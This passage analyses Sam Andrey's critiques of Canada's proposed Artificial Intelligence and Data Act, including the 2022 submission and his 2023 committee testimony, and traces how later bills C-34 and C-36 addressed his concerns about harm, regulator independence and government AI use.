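Andrey's views are clearer on AI law than on the Safe Social Media Act. He signed a long critique of the government's previous AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), and answered MPs' questions about it a year later. The government introduced AIDA on June 16, 2022, as the third part of Bill C-27. The rest of C-27 would have rewritten privacy law for businesses and created a tribunal to hear appeals in privacy cases.

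AIDA was mainly about "high-impact" AI systems. A company responsible for one would have had to assess whether it could cause harm or produce biased output, reduce those risks, and keep records of what it had done. According to the law firm BLG (2022), the company would also have had to notify the minister of innovation, science and industry if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. Knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that caused serious physical or psychological harm would have been an offence. But the bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so MPs had to judge the law without knowing which systems it covered.

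The minister would also have enforced the law. If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken it, the minister could order an audit, which the company could do itself or pay someone else to do. The minister could name a senior official in the industry department, ISED, as AI and Data Commissioner and delegate to that person any power except making regulations.

### The joint submission

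*AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, a submission dated November 2, 2022, identified five problems with the bill. Its six authors, who worked with research centres at TMU, McGill and Princeton, were Christelle Tessono, Yuan Stevens, Momin Malik, Sonja Solomun, Supriya Dwivedi and Andrey. Andrey is listed last, and he later told MPs that Tessono led the TMU team, so his co-authors may have contributed more than he did to the detailed legal argument.

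Andrey and his co-authors first complained that the government had not consulted the public. ISED had recently held consultations on a quantum strategy and on bankruptcy rules. The only consultations they knew of on AIDA were talks with the government's own AI advisory council, which left no public record.

They also thought the bill gave the minister too much control over enforcement and companies too much control over audits. They cited a two-year study of environmental audits in which auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool than when they were paid by the firms they inspected. They suggested three possible regulators: the Privacy Commissioner, a new tribunal, or an expanded version of the privacy tribunal that C-27 proposed.

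AIDA's exemption for government was the third problem. Public bodies had already used AI in troubling ways. For example, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police unlawfully used facial recognition from Clearview AI.

The fourth point, a more technical one, was about which systems the bill covered. C-27's privacy rules covered systems that assist or replace human judgment, while AIDA covered systems that process data about human activities. A system making a kind of decision that no person had ever made could fall outside the privacy rules, and one processing data about machines could fall outside AIDA.

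Tessono and colleagues argued that the bill relied too heavily on record-keeping and disclosure to protect human rights. They wanted people to have the right to object to automated processing and appeal the resulting decisions. They also proposed stronger protection for children and bans on some uses of AI, including most facial recognition in public places.

The complaint about definitions had the most success. According to Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023), the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the text of the government's amendments to the committee studying the bill on November 28, 2023. They included a new definition of an AI system that did not depend on particular techniques, close to what the authors had wanted. The lack of consultation was harder to fix by amendment.

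### Harm to groups

Andrey appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) on November 2, 2023, exactly a year after the submission. The committee's *Evidence* (2023) records three concerns that he hoped MPs could address if AIDA went ahead.

Andrey began with the definition of harm, which covered physical or psychological harm to individuals, damage to their property, and their economic losses. He said harm can be difficult to prove in a single case and become evident only across a population. He also said the definition would miss election interference, environmental damage and collective harm to children.

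Suppose an employer uses an AI filter on 2,000 equally qualified applicants, 1,000 from each of two groups. The filter rejects 600 people from the first group and 750 from the second. If it had treated the groups alike, it would have rejected about 600 from the second group too, so bias probably denied about 150 people an interview. Nobody can tell which 150 they were, so each of the 750 can show only about a one-in-five chance that bias caused their rejection, which is well short of proof.

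AIDA would still have covered this employer. The duty to reduce the risk of "biased output" was separate from the duty on harm, and a company could meet it by comparing rejection rates, without waiting for an applicant to prove anything. The bill defined biased output, like harm, in terms of individuals, but hiring is still a weaker example for Andrey's argument than election interference, which may cause no individual loss.

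*Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023) has a separate heading for collective harm, which was not one of the five problems in the 2022 submission. The Dais wrote the 2023 document with McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy after a roundtable of more than 30 people that October. It lists Andrey as a participant and names no individual authors, so it is weaker evidence of his views than his testimony, although the two overlap closely.

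The government's proposed amendments addressed part of Andrey's critique. In a letter to the committee, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) proposed seven classes of high-impact system, the first being those used in employment. Cabinet would have to consider human rights and "social harms" before changing the list. The government included systems that moderate and rank online content partly because of their effects on society as a whole, even where they did not immediately harm a particular person.

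But the proposed amendments did not change the definition of harm, as the marked-up text in Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023) shows. Social harm could bring a system under the law, but the company running it would still have assessed harm to individuals. Andrey's objection therefore still applied, in a narrower form.

### A commissioner inside the department

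His second concern was that ISED's minister would have to both promote and regulate the AI industry. He wanted a commissioner independent of the minister, ideally appointed by Parliament, with enough money and staff to do the job.

Champagne argues in his letter that AIDA would protect Canadians from biased systems and that, without the law, Canada would lose its appeal to investors. Both aims can be reasons to pass a law, but they are more likely to conflict when an official has to decide whether to penalise a company that the department has funded.

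According to The Dais, ISED defended having policymakers and enforcers answer to the same minister by arguing that AI changes quickly, so the two groups need to work closely together. That is a reasonable argument for sharing information but a poor one for sharing a minister. The Commissioner of Competition, whom cabinet appoints, already enforces the law without reporting directly to the minister.

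Andrey was flexible about how to achieve independence. When Liberal MP Viviane Lapointe asked about the difficulties of enforcement, he said he could see both sides of giving the work to the Privacy Commissioner, who had relevant expertise but whose field did not cover all the risks of AI. He said cabinet should "at the very least" make the appointment, though he called that arrangement imperfect.

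He also wanted to let individuals complain to the commissioner and let the commissioner audit companies pre-emptively. Under the bill, the minister needed reasonable grounds to start an investigation, which Andrey called "a very high bar". That is probably an overstatement, since police need reasonable grounds for an ordinary search warrant. He made a better point later in the meeting, when he noted that the bill had no complaint process and no protection for whistleblowers. Without these, the minister would have struggled to find grounds for an investigation, however low the bar.

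The amendments were meant to clarify and strengthen the commissioner's role. They would have given the commissioner more power to share information with other regulators, which Andrey had also requested because many investigations would involve privacy and competition as well as AI. The five aims in Champagne's letter did not include the commissioner's independence from the minister.

### Government's own use of AI

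Andrey's third concern was that AIDA applied only to the private sector. A company selling facial recognition to the police would have had to follow the law, but the public servants using it would not have. He called this a double standard and contrasted it with the European Union's approach.

Champagne replied in his letter that the government already had stricter duties under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms and had to follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal federal policy. He added that AIDA would still regulate private companies that supplied public bodies, and the seven classes included systems for courts and police.

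This answers part of the objection, because testing a tool before it reaches the police can uncover bias in the software but does little about an officer who relies on a weak match. The directive isn't law, and The Dais said it did not cover internal uses such as hiring. The supplier rule also had a large gap in the bill as introduced. Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a coalition concerned with national security law, told the same meeting that AIDA exempted private companies' products when they were under the direction of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's intelligence agencies.

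Still, extending the bill to all of government would have been difficult. Hospitals and many police forces come under provincial authority, and a commissioner inside ISED would have been badly placed to investigate other departments. The 2022 submission recommended that AIDA apply to all government institutions. A year later, Andrey acknowledged that this "would not be an easy amendment job" and asked Parliament to make public sector rules a priority, with proper consultation. That request was more realistic, although it would have left the gap open for longer.

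### Whether rules help adoption

Andrey didn't want the committee to think he was against AI. He said that only about four per cent of Canadian businesses used it and that more would under a responsible legal framework. Small companies without lawyers, in particular, would want assurance that the systems they bought were safe to use.

Business use of AI has grown quickly without such a law, though a good one might have increased it further. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that 19.2 per cent of businesses used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the year before the survey, which ran from April 1 to May 6, 2026. The figure was 12.2 per cent in 2025 and 6.1 per cent in 2024. Andrey's four per cent figure for 2023 may come from a survey with different questions, so it is only roughly comparable.

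Bloc Québécois MP Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay pointed to contrary evidence at the time. In The Dais's own report from the previous month, only two per cent of companies cited security or privacy concerns, and even fewer cited legal obstacles. Andrey replied that regulation was one of several conditions for adoption, along with skills and workforce development.

The 2026 survey supports his argument somewhat more. Businesses most often cited cybersecurity and privacy concerns as a barrier (13.4 per cent), ahead of cost (10.6 per cent). But 40 per cent of businesses said AI was not relevant to them, and a safety law would be unlikely to change their minds.

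### Misinformation and free expression

Lapointe also asked Andrey how C-27 might deal with misinformation. He said he was pleasantly surprised that AIDA might cover the systems that recommend posts on social media, since the government's separate online safety bill, later introduced as C-63, might not go far enough.

For false information, he preferred what he called a "more speech" approach over censorship. Fact-checkers could add context to posts, and platforms could label deepfakes. He distinguished misinformation from more clearly illegal material such as hate speech, and said any law should require companies to consider freedom of expression alongside its other aims.

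He was also wary of automated moderation. He said that filters aimed at Hamas were catching legitimate pro-Palestinian posts, and that users should be able to get an explanation and appeal to a human, as EU law allowed. This answers concerns about free speech better than The Dais's 2026 commentaries on platform regulation did. However, his faith in labels now looks optimistic, because his colleagues Lockhart and Tessono later found that small labels did not work.

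### "Maybe a three"

Conservative MP Ryan Williams asked the witnesses to rate AIDA from 1 (terrible) to 10 (good). Andrey gave it "maybe a three". He said that he might be more charitable than the others, and that the bill was "well intended" but needed a lot of improvement.

| Witness | Score | What the witness wanted for AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Andrey, The Dais | 3 | Amendments if it went ahead |
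| Daniel Konikoff, Canadian Civil Liberties Association | 2, after first saying below 5 | A fresh start, separation from C-27 or a fundamental rethink |
| Tim McSorley, International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group | 2 | Withdrawal |
| Sharon Polsky, Privacy and Access Council of Canada | 1 to 1.5 | Separation from C-27 |
| John Lawford and Yuka Sai, Public Interest Advocacy Centre | 1 each | Rejection of all of C-27 |
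| Matthew Hatfield, OpenMedia | "between a three and an undeciphered symbol" | Separation from C-27 and a full public consultation |

Andrey had the highest clear score, but the comparison is narrow because the other witnesses came from civil liberties, privacy and consumer groups, and nobody on the panel came from the AI industry. The witnesses also agreed more than the ratings show. For instance, Hatfield and McSorley both objected to the commissioner's lack of independence, and Konikoff criticised the bill's narrow idea of harm.

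They disagreed mainly about what to do next. None of them argued for passing the bill quickly, but Champagne wrote in his letter that it was "pivotal that we pass AIDA now". He warned that otherwise AI would stay unregulated in Canada for many more years, and that people's expectations would be hard to change once the technology was everywhere.

McSorley answered the argument from urgency by saying that the government did not expect to finish AIDA's regulations until 2025, which left time to consult the public and start again. Hatfield saw no reason for Canada to act before its peers. He feared that weak early rules would make the country an "AI dumping ground" for practices others had banned.

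There was a strong case for starting again because AIDA left so much to regulation, but that depended on a later government wanting to try. Andrey's approach would have kept the existing bill, but ministers had shown little sign of wanting the changes to the regulator that it required.

### What followed

The bill never left committee and, like C-63, died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Champagne's warning about delay has held up well. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, wrote in 2026 that Canada still had no binding rules for developing and operating AI.

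Solomon, the AI minister, has suggested that he will not revive AIDA wholesale. He appointed an AI Strategy Task Force in September 2025, but Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada's AI task force is split*, published by the business news site The Logic, that its members gave him conflicting advice. Benjamin Bergen, then head of a lobby group for growing technology companies, thought it was the wrong time for sweeping regulation. Daniel Debow, chair of the policy group Build Canada, wanted Ottawa to apply existing laws and avoid new ones that could "stifle AI adoption", roughly the opposite of what Andrey had told the committee. Joelle Pineau of the AI company Cohere also preferred existing laws, with a central unit to help departments write rules for their own sectors.

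Others wanted binding rules. Shelly Bruce, a former head of Canada's signals intelligence agency, proposed minimum security standards for large or widely used models and mandatory reporting of serious incidents. Doyin Adeyemi, a law and management student, called for bans on some uses of AI and a new commission with the power to audit. Taylor Owen recommended a digital safety commission for social platforms and consumer AI.

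The government has since moved closest to Owen's idea, and there is no separate AI act. On June 15, 2026, five days after C-34 appeared, Solomon introduced a privacy bill, C-36. According to DLA Piper (2026), the new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would enforce both laws and could issue binding orders, impose penalties and conduct audits.

These bills address only one of Andrey's three concerns, the one about the regulator, and only partly. The commission would have real powers and sit outside ISED. Cabinet would appoint it, which was the minimum Andrey said he could accept. But OpenMedia objects on its campaign page *Fix Bill C-36* that the commission would report to Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting AI investment. The change is arguably a step backwards for privacy, because the commission would take over enforcement from the Privacy Commissioner, who answers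 to Parliament. The commission would also have no general authority over AI systems. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told The Logic that the government had not yet explained how it would regulate AI tools themselves.

Neither bill deals with collective harm from AI in general. C-34 covers hatred, which can injure a whole group, but only on the services it regulates. C-36 would make companies more open about automated decisions, so a rejected job applicant might learn that an employer had used a filter. That alone would not show how rejection rates differ between groups.

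Neither proposal covers the government's own use of AI. C-36 applies to the private sector, as The Logic (2026) reported when Solomon introduced it. The Treasury Board has started a public registry of the automated tools that federal departments use, but Hemmadi described it in February 2026 as "just a spreadsheet".
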